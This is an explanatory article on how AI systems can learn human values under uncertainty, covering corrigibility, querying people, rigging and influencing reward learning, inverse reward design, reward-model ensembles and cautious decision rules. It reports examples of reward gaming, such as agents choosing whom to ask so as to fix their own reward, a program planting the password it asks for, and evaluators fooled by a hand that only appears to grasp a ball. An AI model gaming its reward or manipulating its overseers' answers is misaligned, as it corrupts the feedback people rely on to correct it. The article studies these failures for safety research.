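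Byrnes objects that some errors damage the means of correcting them. He expects trouble with what it means for people to want something, with the norms of human communication, and with the AI's inclination to monitor itself. He doubts that the AI's preferences would drift back if they drifted in any of these respects.

A toy calculation shows where Christiano and Byrnes disagree. Suppose an AI has 100 mistaken beliefs about what people want. Each month it corrects 20% of them and picks up 5 new ones as it learns. The total falls towards 25, where the AI corrects as many mistakes each month as it picks up. If it corrects only 2% a month, the total rises towards 250. Christiano's argument requires the correction rate to stay high, while Byrnes worries about mistakes that lower it.

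In Christiano's defence, changes to a capable AI need not be random. An AI that wanted to remain helpful would refuse a change that it expected to make it less helpful, much as most people would refuse a pill that made them more willing to murder. But an AI can't fully predict how a new insight will affect its goals before it has the insight. Developers also lack an accepted measure of corrigibility, so they can't train for it as directly as they train for accurate predictions.

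*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, understand its problems and fix them. If that is right, correction depends on engineers as well as on the AI, and it fixes only the faults the engineers can find and understand. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* includes the intermediate view that the basin may be thin in some directions and thick in others. An AI that tried to work out values roughly as people do might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them, if it started close enough to human judgement. Byrnes is uncertain and leans towards pessimism.

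### Too many questions, or too late

Even clear questions are a problem if there are too many of them. A KWIK learner may ask a million questions about a rule with 40 conditions. At ten seconds per answer and eight hours a day, one person would need about a year without a day off to answer them.

People may also answer less carefully when they are asked more questions. Of the two systems that each made 110 predictions, one asked 68 questions and missed 2 errors, while the other asked 35 and missed 5. If a person answers 98% of questions correctly when asked 35, but only 90% when asked 68, the first system averages 6.8 wrong answers plus 2 missed errors, or 8.8 mistakes in all. The second averages 0.7 plus 5, or 5.7. The system that asks more therefore makes more mistakes, although it would have made fewer if the person had still answered 98% correctly.

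Asking about a rule can replace many questions about single cases. If the robot asks "Should I keep things that the children have made?", one answer covers every future drawing. But the answer is another human statement that the robot has to apply to new situations, such as finding a half-eaten biscuit that a child has decorated.

The robot can also ask too late. If it sweeps the whole floor before examining what it has collected, it will have crumpled the drawing by the time it finds that its hypotheses conflict. It needs to compare how the whole plan scores under each hypothesis before starting, because checking only the next movement may reveal no conflict until the damage is done. When events move too fast for a person to reply, the system has to ask about imagined cases in advance, as ReQueST does.

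### People without the facts or a settled view

Suppose the robot messages its user at work: "There is a sheet of paper on the floor. Shall I discard it?" The user says yes without knowing that the sheet is the child's drawing. Adding a photograph would fix this. In general, giving people the facts they lack works when the system knows what those facts are and can explain them.

People's feedback can be wrong when they misjudge what an AI has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Language models have also led evaluators who were short of time or expertise to overrate answers and programs.

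Lang and Forré propose to interpret feedback according to what the person believed had happened. If the evaluator approved because the hand seemed to have grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good and says nothing in favour of hovering in front of the ball. Their theory describes each outcome by a list of features and assumes that the person gives each feature a fixed weight:

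rating = Σ (amount of the feature the person believes is present) × (weight)

true value = Σ (amount of the feature really present) × (weight)

The weights are the same in both lines. A system that knows what the person believed can therefore work out the weights from the ratings and apply them to what really happened. One of the paper's examples is about code with a security flaw, and a smaller version of it needs only two programs.

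| Program | Real features | What the reviewer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a security flaw | Works, has a security flaw | −5 |
| B | Works, has a security flaw | Works | 5 |

The reviewer rates B at 5 because it works, so working has a weight of 5. A also works but has a security flaw, and its rating of −5 means that the flaw has a weight of −10. B has the same flaw, so its true value is 5 − 10 = −5, despite its rating of 5. A learner that ignored the reviewer's beliefs would have opposite ratings for two programs with the same features, and might average them to 0.

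If the reviewer had seen only B, no calculation could recover the weight on security flaws, because a reward function that gave extra points for flaws would fit the rating as well as one that penalised them. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of every possible outcome if each outcome's real features are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the person believed they saw. The person can miss a kind of flaw in some cases, but must notice it in others and be able to separate it from other features. If a reviewer noticed security flaws only in messy code, and never saw messy code without one, we couldn't tell from the ratings which of the two they disliked.

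The method requires the system to know both that B is flawed and that the reviewer missed the flaw. A system that knows this could often tell the reviewer about the flaw instead, so the method is most useful when the flaw is too hard to explain.

Nobody can write down exactly what an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent the evaluator's true values and beliefs and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest representing the real features with the internal activity of a very capable AI model. A second version of the model, perhaps prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or saved from an earlier stage of training, would represent what the evaluator believes. Developers would fit the weights to human ratings using the second version, then apply them to the first.

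They haven't tested this proposal, and they call matching the person's beliefs its most speculative part. A model that imitates human mistakes in its answers may still represent the truth internally. If so, it would treat the reviewer as having noticed B's flaw and count the 5 points in the flaw's favour. The main theory also assumes that people can give exact scores, but most preference data consists of comparisons. Comparisons don't determine the scores' zero point, and for typical AI models this breaks the guarantee.

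Knowing what people believe is also not enough when they have no settled preference. Before the first heart transplant, doctors might have had no firm view on whether a patient was dead once surgeons had removed the heart. An immediate answer might reflect the wording of the question more than any lasting view. Letting people reply "I don't know" helps, because the system can then keep both hypotheses, act cautiously and ask again after people have had time to think. But the delay also gives the system more time to influence what they conclude.

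### When the system can influence the answer

A system that chooses its questions has some control over the answers it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. It gives the example of an algorithm that indirectly earns reward when a user types in the correct password, and so has an incentive to tell the user the password while supposedly asking for it.

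Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the reply as final. Success is easier in banking, so the banker reward function gives 10 points and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so a child who maximises the final score will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask also chooses the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

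Now suppose that asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her is the worse choice under both functions. Asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function.

A learning process is unriggable if the system's behaviour can't change the reward function that it expects to learn on average:

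E[R | h, π] is the same for every policy π

Here h is what has happened so far, R is the reward function learned by the end, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ordinary Bayesian learning has this property. For example, the cleaning robot gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.9, and asking will raise that probability to 1 with probability 0.9 or lower it to 0 with probability 0.1. Its average after asking is still 0.9, so the robot can't make A more probable on average by choosing a different question.

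An unriggable process can still be manipulated in some ways. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is assigned a side by coin toss and has the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to making its opponent win, while the toss still decides which side it plays. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

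A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment, meaning a full account of how the world responds to the system's actions. The environment fixes how probable each reward function is, and the system's actions only help it find out which environment it is in. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled.

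Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Each career is then equally likely to be correct whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable. In the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certainly correct and asking the father makes medicine certainly correct, and no fact about that environment could make both true.

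Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid game and trained agents on it by trial and error. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent, which accepts the first answer it gets, with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

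| What the parents will say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each 50–50, independently | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, 50–50 | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

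In the first case, the standard agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would replace an even mixture of the two reward functions with the less rewarding one. These agents are tiny, and the researchers designed the game to show the problem, so the results show that the incentive exists but not how strong it would be in a practical system.

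The second agent uses a counterfactual, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the AI's goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own goal. If the goal is instead whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the AI on, a note written by the AI is no evidence of what its goal is.

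This fix requires the AI to estimate an answer that people may never give. Its designers also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" in advance, a problem Armstrong and colleagues don't solve. They add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. But designers would want to be able to modify it, because a new situation may show that they defined "asking" badly.

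## Rules for acting when the hypotheses still disagree

A system that can't get a trustworthy answer in time still has to choose what to do, even if it chooses to leave things as they are, so it needs a rule that turns conflicting scores into one choice. The cleaning robot can discard the child's drawing, put it on the table or leave it on the floor. Hypothesis A (the user wants clear floors) has a probability of 0.9 and gives these actions 10, 3 and 0 points, while hypothesis B (the user wants valued things kept) gives them −50, 2 and 0. If the robot maximises expected value, it discards the drawing. Under several other rules it keeps the drawing, but for some of them this depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero point.

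### Maximin, defaults and regret

Maximin picks the action whose worst score is highest:

choose x to maximise minᵢ rᵢ(x)

where rᵢ(x) is the score of action x under hypothesis i. The worst scores are −50 for discarding the drawing, 2 for the table and 0 for the floor, so the robot puts it on the table. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the robot would do the same if B had a probability of one in a million. That is useful when the probabilities have little support, as with the robot's nine-to-one odds, and wasteful when they are reliable.

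A designer can instead name a default action x₀ and let the system depart from it only for an action that is at least as good under every hypothesis:

rᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ(x₀) for every i

Suppose the default is to leave the drawing on the floor. Moving the drawing to the table passes the test, because it gains 3 points under A and 2 under B. Discarding it fails, because it gains 10 under A but loses 50 under B. When several actions pass, the system needs another rule to choose between them, such as picking the one with the highest expected value. When none pass, it takes the default. The guarantee is weak if the default is bad, as leaving the drawing on the floor would be if the floor were about to flood.

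Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

choose x to minimise maxᵢ [max_y rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(x)]

The term in brackets is the regret of x under hypothesis i. The largest regret is 52 for discarding, 7 for the table and 10 for the floor, so the robot again chooses the table.

Under this rule, adding an option that the robot rejects can change its choice among the other options. Suppose the robot could also vacuum up everything on the floor, toys included, which scores 60 under A and −100 under B. The largest regrets become 52 for discarding the drawing, 57 for the table, 60 for the floor and 102 for vacuuming, so the robot now discards the drawing.

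### The zero-point problem

Adding the same number to all of B's scores doesn't change the preferences they represent, and training on comparisons doesn't determine that number. But adding 60 to B's scores reverses the choice under maximin.

| Action | Score under A | Score under B, plus 60 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the drawing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Put it on the table | 3 | 62 | 3 |
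| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Discarding the drawing still scores 52 points below the table option under B. But B's scores are now so high that the other two actions each get their worst score under A, so the robot chooses the action that scores highest under A.

Regret and comparison with a default both use differences between scores under the same hypothesis, so the 60 cancels and both rules still choose the table. Designers can fix maximin the same way, by subtracting the default's score under each hypothesis from every score under that hypothesis.

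Minimax regret still depends on the choice of units. Dividing all of B's scores by 10 doesn't change B's preferences either, but it reduces the regret of discarding from 52 to 5.2. The table still has a regret of 7 under A, so minimax regret now discards the drawing. The Bradley–Terry formula sets the unit by how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake.

One proposal is to put all the hypotheses on a standard scale. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* sets 0 at the average score of a "random dictator", a system that picks a hypothesis at random and does what it recommends, and sets 1 at the best achievable score. If A and B are equally likely to be picked, the random dictator averages 6.5 under A and −24 under B. On the new scale, discarding the drawing scores 1 under A and −1 under B, and the table option scores −1 under A and 1 under B.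 The scale removes the arbitrary units, but it also removes the information that discarding the drawing is a disaster under B, while the table option is only a mild disappointment under A.

### Penalties for variance and bad tails

Designers who have usable probabilities can keep the expected value and subtract a penalty for risk. The simplest penalty uses the variance of an action's score across the hypotheses:

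score = mean − λ × variance

Discarding the drawing has a mean of 4 and a variance of 324, while the table has a mean of 2.9 and a variance of 0.09. The robot chooses the table for any λ above about 0.0034.

Penalizing variance also lowers an option's score for outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose the robot could frame the drawing, for 3 points under A and 40 under B. Framing is never worse than the table and may be much better. But its variance is about 123, so with λ = 0.05 it scores 6.7 − 6.2, or about 0.5, and the robot chooses the table, which scores 2.9.

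A tail penalty scores an action only by its bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. For discarding the drawing, the worst 10% is exactly the case where B is right, so its CVaR is −50, compared with 2 for the table. If B had a probability of 0.001, the worst 10% would consist mostly of cases where A is right, and discarding would have the higher CVaR, at 9.4. A tail penalty therefore lets the robot disregard disasters that are unlikely enough, which maximin never does.

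Neither penalty solves the zero-point problem. Adding 60 to B's scores gives discarding a score of 10 under both hypotheses, so it has no variance or bad tail to penalize.

### Adding logarithms

Armstrong suggests a different compromise for an AI trained on videos of happy humans. If R₁ rewards happy humans and R₂ rewards videos of them, the AI could maximise log R₁ + log R₂. He expects this to produce a lot of videos, but also a lot of happy humans.

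Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources and spends x of them on R₁ and the rest on R₂, so that R₁ = x and R₂ = 10(100 − x). The rules divide the resources very differently.

| Rule | Units spent on R₁ | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Minimax regret | 9.1 | 9.1 | 909 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Maximin | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The plain sum equals 1,000 − 9x, which is highest when R₁ gets nothing. The sum of logarithms is ln x + ln 10 + ln(100 − x). The factor of 10 is now an added constant, so it doesn't affect the best x, which is 50. If someone changed R₂'s units so that R₂ = 100 − x, maximin and minimax regret would both move to 50, while the logarithm rule would still give 50. The logarithm rule depends on proportional changes, so doubling one reward makes up for halving the other. Designers can also weight the logarithms by probability. With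 weights of 0.9 for R₁ and 0.1 for R₂, R₁ would get 90 units.

The rule works only with positive rewards, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Its choice also depends on where each reward's zero is set. If we add 100 to R₁, the AI maximises ln(x + 100) + ln(100 − x) and chooses x = 0, because R₁ already scores 100 there. Measuring both rewards as gains over a default fixes the zero, and gives the formula that economists call the Nash bargaining solution. The rule then needs at least one option that beats the default under every hypothesis, and in the drawing example only the table does.

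For preference models, designers can avoid negative numbers by comparing each response x with a reference response x_ref:

Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x_ref))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each σ is model i's probability that a person would prefer x to the reference. Adding the logarithms multiplies these probabilities, so a response scores well only if it has a reasonable chance of being preferred under every model. Suppose one response beats the reference by 6 points under one model and loses by 3 under another, while a second response wins by 1 under both. The first has the higher plain sum (3 against 2), but the second has the higher sum of logarithms (−0.63 against −3.05).

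The next table shows the robot's choice under each rule, first with the original scores and then after the two changes to B that leave B's preferences the same.

| Rule | Original scores | 60 added to B | B divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Maximin | Table | Discard | Table |
| Improvement on leaving it | Table | Table | Table |
| Minimax regret | Table | Table | Discard |
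| Mean − 0.05 × variance | Table | Discard | Discard |
| Average of worst 10% | Table | Discard | Table |
| Logarithms of gains over leaving it | Table | Table | Table |

The two rules that choose the table in every column rely on the default being sensible. They can also leave the system with that default as its only option, and this becomes more likely as the set of plausible hypotheses grows.

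### An argument for averaging

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that taking the minimum across hypotheses wastes what the designer knows about trade-offs. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 quantities is essential, so that losing it makes everything else worthless, but nobody knows which one. A plan would raise the world's other value from 100 to 150 and lose one of the 1,000 quantities. On average, the plan is worth 150 × 0.999, or 149.85. But under one hypothesis the plan loses the essential quantity and is worth 0, so a system that maximises the minimum rejects it.

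The same rule can also make a system reckless. If one of the quantities has already fallen to 0, the minimum stays at 0 unless the system can restore it. The system would then reduce the other value from 100 to 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring the first, because the rule ranks any chance of a positive minimum above a guaranteed 0. Under the averaged score, this would be a loss of nearly all the remaining value for almost no expected gain.

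The post concludes that designers should include their reasons for caution in the scores they average. If they prefer maximin because the robot might destroy something irreplaceable, they can lower B's score for discarding. If that score is below −61, a robot that maximizes expected value will also choose the table. The post says that this argument is "not fully proven", and acknowledges that using the minimum may be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down all their trade-offs.

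Averaging is better if the designer can state the stakes and the probabilities roughly correctly. In the drawing example, though, no amount of litter could support the 0.9 probability. Maximin doesn't need that probability, but it does need comparable scores, and a designer who can't justify the 0.9 may not be able to justify the −61 either.

### Inverse reward design

All these rules start from a set of hypotheses. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete system that derives the set from a reward function written by a designer and then plans cautiously. The robot treats this function as evidence about its goal, whereas robots normally treat it as the definition of the goal. It assumes that the designer chose a function that would produce good behaviour in the training environment, and had no other situation in mind.

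The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. If w is the true list of weights and w̃ is the list the designer wrote, the model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(w̃))

Here φ(w̃) is the average amount of each feature that a robot following w̃ would produce in the training environment, so w·φ(w̃) is how good that behaviour really is. A higher β means a more competent designer. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

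P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ(w′)) over every list w′ that the designer could have written. It is hard to calculate because each list requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a sample of possible lists, or by working out how a robot following w̃ would behave in training and treating that behaviour as demonstrations by the designer.

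Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and, in training, can reach its target over six squares of dirt or four of grass. The designer writes a reward function that sends it over the dirt. The true extra penalty for grass is either 0 or 1 point per square, with equal prior probability. If it is 0, the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −4, so a designer with β = 1, choosing between two reward functions that each produce one of the routes, would pick the one for dirt with a probability of 12%. If it is 1, the grass route scores −8 and the probability of picking dirt is 88%. Given the designer's choice, the posterior probability that the grass penalty is 1 point is therefore 88%.

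The training map has no red squares, and the designer's function gives them no points. Suppose their true value is either −10 or +10 each, with equal probability. Any function the designer might write would perform the same in training under either value, so the posterior stays at 50–50.

In a new environment, the robot can cross three red squares or go round on seven squares of dirt. The red route scores −33 if the red squares are lava and 27 if they are gold, for an average of −3, and the dirt route scores −7. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the red route, just as it would if it took the designer's function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty has no effect. They instead use maximin over a sample of weights from the posterior, which makes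 the robot go round. This saves the robot if the red squares are lava, but scores 34 points less than crossing if they are gold.

The planner also needs a zero point. If the designer happens to code one action's features as all zeros, maximin will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
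- **The average features from training.** An uncertain robot tries to produce the same mix of features as it would have in training.
- **The other available routes.** The robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every weighting.

The training average worked best in their first comparison. They suspect this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

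Taking the worst case separately for each step was much more robust than taking it for the whole route. Suppose the sample contains two weightings, one with lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other with these values swapped. A route that crosses one square of each scores 0 under both, so the whole-route minimum shows no danger. The step-by-step minimum counts each square as −10, for a total of −20. No single hypothesis in the sample gives this score, but it protects the robot when the sample is too small to include a weighting in which lava and ice are both bad.

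The main experiment used grid maps called Lavaland. Apart from the targets, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task. In the first, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, but the designer had never considered lava. In the second, two sensors agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the last two, the robot had no lava feature. It worked from 50 raw measurements in one, and from a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets in the other.

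The robot entered lava less often when it used inverse reward design with cautious planning than when it followed the written reward. In the two-sensor version, it preferred targets that both sensors recognised. The version with raw measurements gave similar results. The version with a classifier was much harder for every method because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and uncertainty about the reward can't protect a robot that has already lost the information it needs to tell them apart.

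The researchers also note that the method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the prior includes a good approximation of the true reward. If a robot observed terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wants. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, partly because the cautious planner avoids gold as well as lava. A follow-up paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists much the same options for cautious planning, including worst-case reward and comparison with baseline features.

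The method has been hard to scale beyond small problems. In a comment on Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled at least one attempt at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, and wrote that it was hard to get working.

### Training language models against cautious rewards

Work on language models has mostly kept the cautious rules but replaced the posterior with an ensemble of preference models. The aim is to prevent overoptimisation, in which a system optimises a learned reward so hard that true quality falls even as the reward rises.

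Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k preference models:

- **Mean:** (1/k) × Σᵢ rᵢ(x)
- **Worst case:** minᵢ rᵢ(x)
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance

The researchers couldn't ask people to judge millions of responses, so they used a preference model with 7 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller preference models on these labels. The members of each ensemble differed only in the random seed used for this training. Some ensembles were trained on the unaltered labels and others on data in which 25% of the labels had been reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

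In the first test, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest combined reward. All three rules improved the final quality over a single preference model, as measured by the 7-billion-parameter judge, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Since the plain mean isn't a cautious rule, much of this gain came from using five models. Caution did matter with noisy labels, because the mean eventually selected worse responses as the number of responses grew, while the worst case and the variance penalty did not.

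The second test used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself, instead of only choosing between its responses. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single preference model, the weight had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimisation, and the language model improved much less. The drift penalty is also a form of caution, with the original model as the default.

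The researchers also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during training on noisy labels. When the language model maximised the mean, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, because the mean can be high even when only some members overrate a response. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. Four or five members were enough, and most reasonable values of λ worked.

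Coste and colleagues reason that the worst-case rule works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But their members all started from the same pretrained model, and models with a shared starting point tend to overrate the same things. The judge was also a language model, so it may have shared some of these faults.

Later work tried to reduce the memory and computation that several preference models require. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to do this by adding an uncertainty estimate to one existing model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several small output layers to one shared network and uses the lowest of their rewards. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but the output layers are then more likely to make the same errors.

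### Choosing a response cautiously

Some work from 2025 and 2026 leaves the language model unchanged and applies caution only when choosing among responses it has already written. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that favouring responses with a high imperfect reward more and more strongly can improve true quality at first and then reduce it. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), adjusts how strongly the selection favours a high reward. Caution, by Yu and colleagues (2026), uses a separate error model to penalise unusual responses. This kind of penalty doesn't require preference models to disagree, so it could work even when they all overrate the same strange response.

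DARC itself selects responses by an "entropic" value:

V = −(1/β) × ln( average of exp(−β × R) )

R is one person's rating of the response, and the average is over people. When β is close to 0, V is close to the average rating, and when β is very large, V approaches the lowest rating. Suppose four people rate one response 10, 10, 10 and 2, and all four rate another response 7. The averages are 8 and 7. With β = 0.1, V is about 7.3 for the first response and 7 for the second, so the system still picks the first. With β = 1, V for the first drops to about 3.4, so the system picks the second.

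Zou and colleagues prove that V equals a softened worst case. A hypothetical opponent can lower the weighted average rating by giving more weight to the unhappy raters, but this adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the original ones. V is the lowest sum of the two that the opponent can reach.

The difference between the average rating and V is the risk premium, and a designer can set an upper limit on it. Adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change the premium. But adding a different constant to each hypothesis's ratings can change which action has the highest V. If we apply the formula to the drawing with β = 0.1, weighting A and B by their probabilities, the robot picks the table. If we add 60 to B's ratings, it discards the drawing instead.

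A second argument for caution concerns small samples. With n ratings for each of K responses, all between a and b, the true average μ of every response satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

μ ≥ m − c × s × √(ln(K/δ) / n) − c × (b − a) × ln(K/δ) / n

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of the response's observed ratings, and c is a fixed constant. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound penalises disagreement because disagreement makes the average harder to estimate. With four times as many ratings and the same spread, the main penalty halves. The entropic penalty doesn't shrink as ratings accumulate, because it represents an aversion to responses that some people dislike, however precisely we know their ratings. A system that is unsure what one person wants needs the lower-bound penalty, whereas using the entropic penalty is a decision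 about how to treat people who want different things.

Zou and colleagues tested their rules on small open models, using one group of people's ratings to select responses and another group's to evaluate them. Their best version, DARC-ε, finds the responses whose V is within a small margin of the highest and picks the one with the least disagreement.

| Method | Average rating | Average disagreement (standard deviation) | Average on the worst 10% of prompts |
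|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| HedgeTune | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

The average rating rose along with the worst ratings, so in this test caution didn't reduce average quality. One likely reason is that the highest estimated average is often an overestimate, particularly when the ratings vary widely. Most of the gain came from divisive prompts. On the 20% of prompts with the least disagreement, DARC-ε won 11% of comparisons with the basic method, lost 9% and tied the rest. On the 20% with the most disagreement, it won 51% and lost 4%.

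Most systems don't have several human ratings for every new response. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each response several times and measure how much a preference model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after accounting for average score and response length. They recommend using it to find prompts that need human attention, but don't claim that it measures human disagreement accurately.

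The DARC paper also tests combining three preference models with a soft worst case, after putting their scores on a common scale for each prompt. DARC-ε beat the basic method on 296 of 500 prompts and lost on 36. This is the paper's closest test to a system with several hypotheses, but the same three models scored responses for both selection and evaluation, so a response that all three overrated would have counted as a win.

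## What caution costs

A cautious system rejects any action that scores badly under even one plausible hypothesis, so it has fewer actions to choose from as the number of plausible hypotheses grows. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible actions and each hypothesis rules out a random 10% of them. With 5 hypotheses, about 590 actions are acceptable under all of them. With 20 hypotheses, about 122 are, and with 50, about 5.

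Real hypotheses overlap more than this. Five near-copies of one network would rule out nearly the same 10% and leave almost 900 actions. Methods such as DivDis and ACE deliberately produce hypotheses that differ. This makes doubtful cases easier to detect, but it makes it harder to find an action that passes under every hypothesis.

### A third hypothesis about the drawing

Suppose the cleaning robot also considers hypothesis C, that the user wants everything except litter left where it is. Without that exception, C would not fit the robot's past experience.

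| Action | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the drawing | 10 | −50 | −50 | −50 | 52 |
| Put it on the table | 3 | 2 | −5 | −5 | 7 |
| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With only A and B, maximin chose the table, but adding C makes it leave the drawing on the floor. The rule that allows only improvements on leaving it there also keeps it on the floor, because moving it is worse under C. Minimax regret still picks the table, because the table loses 5 points under C, fewer than the 7 it already loses under A. It would switch to the floor if the table scored below −10 under C.

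Leaving one drawing on the floor does little harm. But a maximin robot that keeps hypothesis C in its set will also leave all toys, socks and books where they are, unless it can ask the user a question whose answer rules C out.

### Vetoes by unlikely hypotheses

Under maximin, hypothesis C can block useful actions no matter how improbable it is. Anyone can also construct a hypothesis that blocks a particular new action by taking one that fits the data and changing only its score for that action, to −1,000. Both versions fit the data equally well because the data contain no case of the action. If the set included one such altered copy for every new action, maximin would allow only familiar actions. Minimax regret would have the same problem, because every new action would have a regret of at least 1,000.

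Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a safety guarantee for an agent that uses this kind of veto. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward among them.

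Let E be an event that has never happened, such as an explosion. For the true world-model μ, there is a copy, μ_E, that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the data fit both equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, c_E. If the copy is in the set, a plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks another plan or, if every plan has a value of 0, hands the decision to a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

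1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and the copy starts out a thousand times less probable than μ. For this formula to guarantee 99% safety, the agent can ignore at most one ten-millionth of its posterior.

The guarantee covers any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, so designers don't have to describe E in advance. But it also covers events they would welcome, such as the first cure for a disease. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid causing any such event, good or bad, until the mentor had caused it once. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice.

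### Dropping the unlikely hypotheses

A designer can limit vetoes by ignoring hypotheses below some probability. If C has a probability of one in a million, a 1% threshold removes it, and a maximin robot again moves the drawing to the table. But a 15% threshold would also remove B, and the robot would throw the drawing away. A threshold also doesn't account for how severe the harm would be, so it treats a 1% chance of a death the same as a 1% chance of a scratched table.

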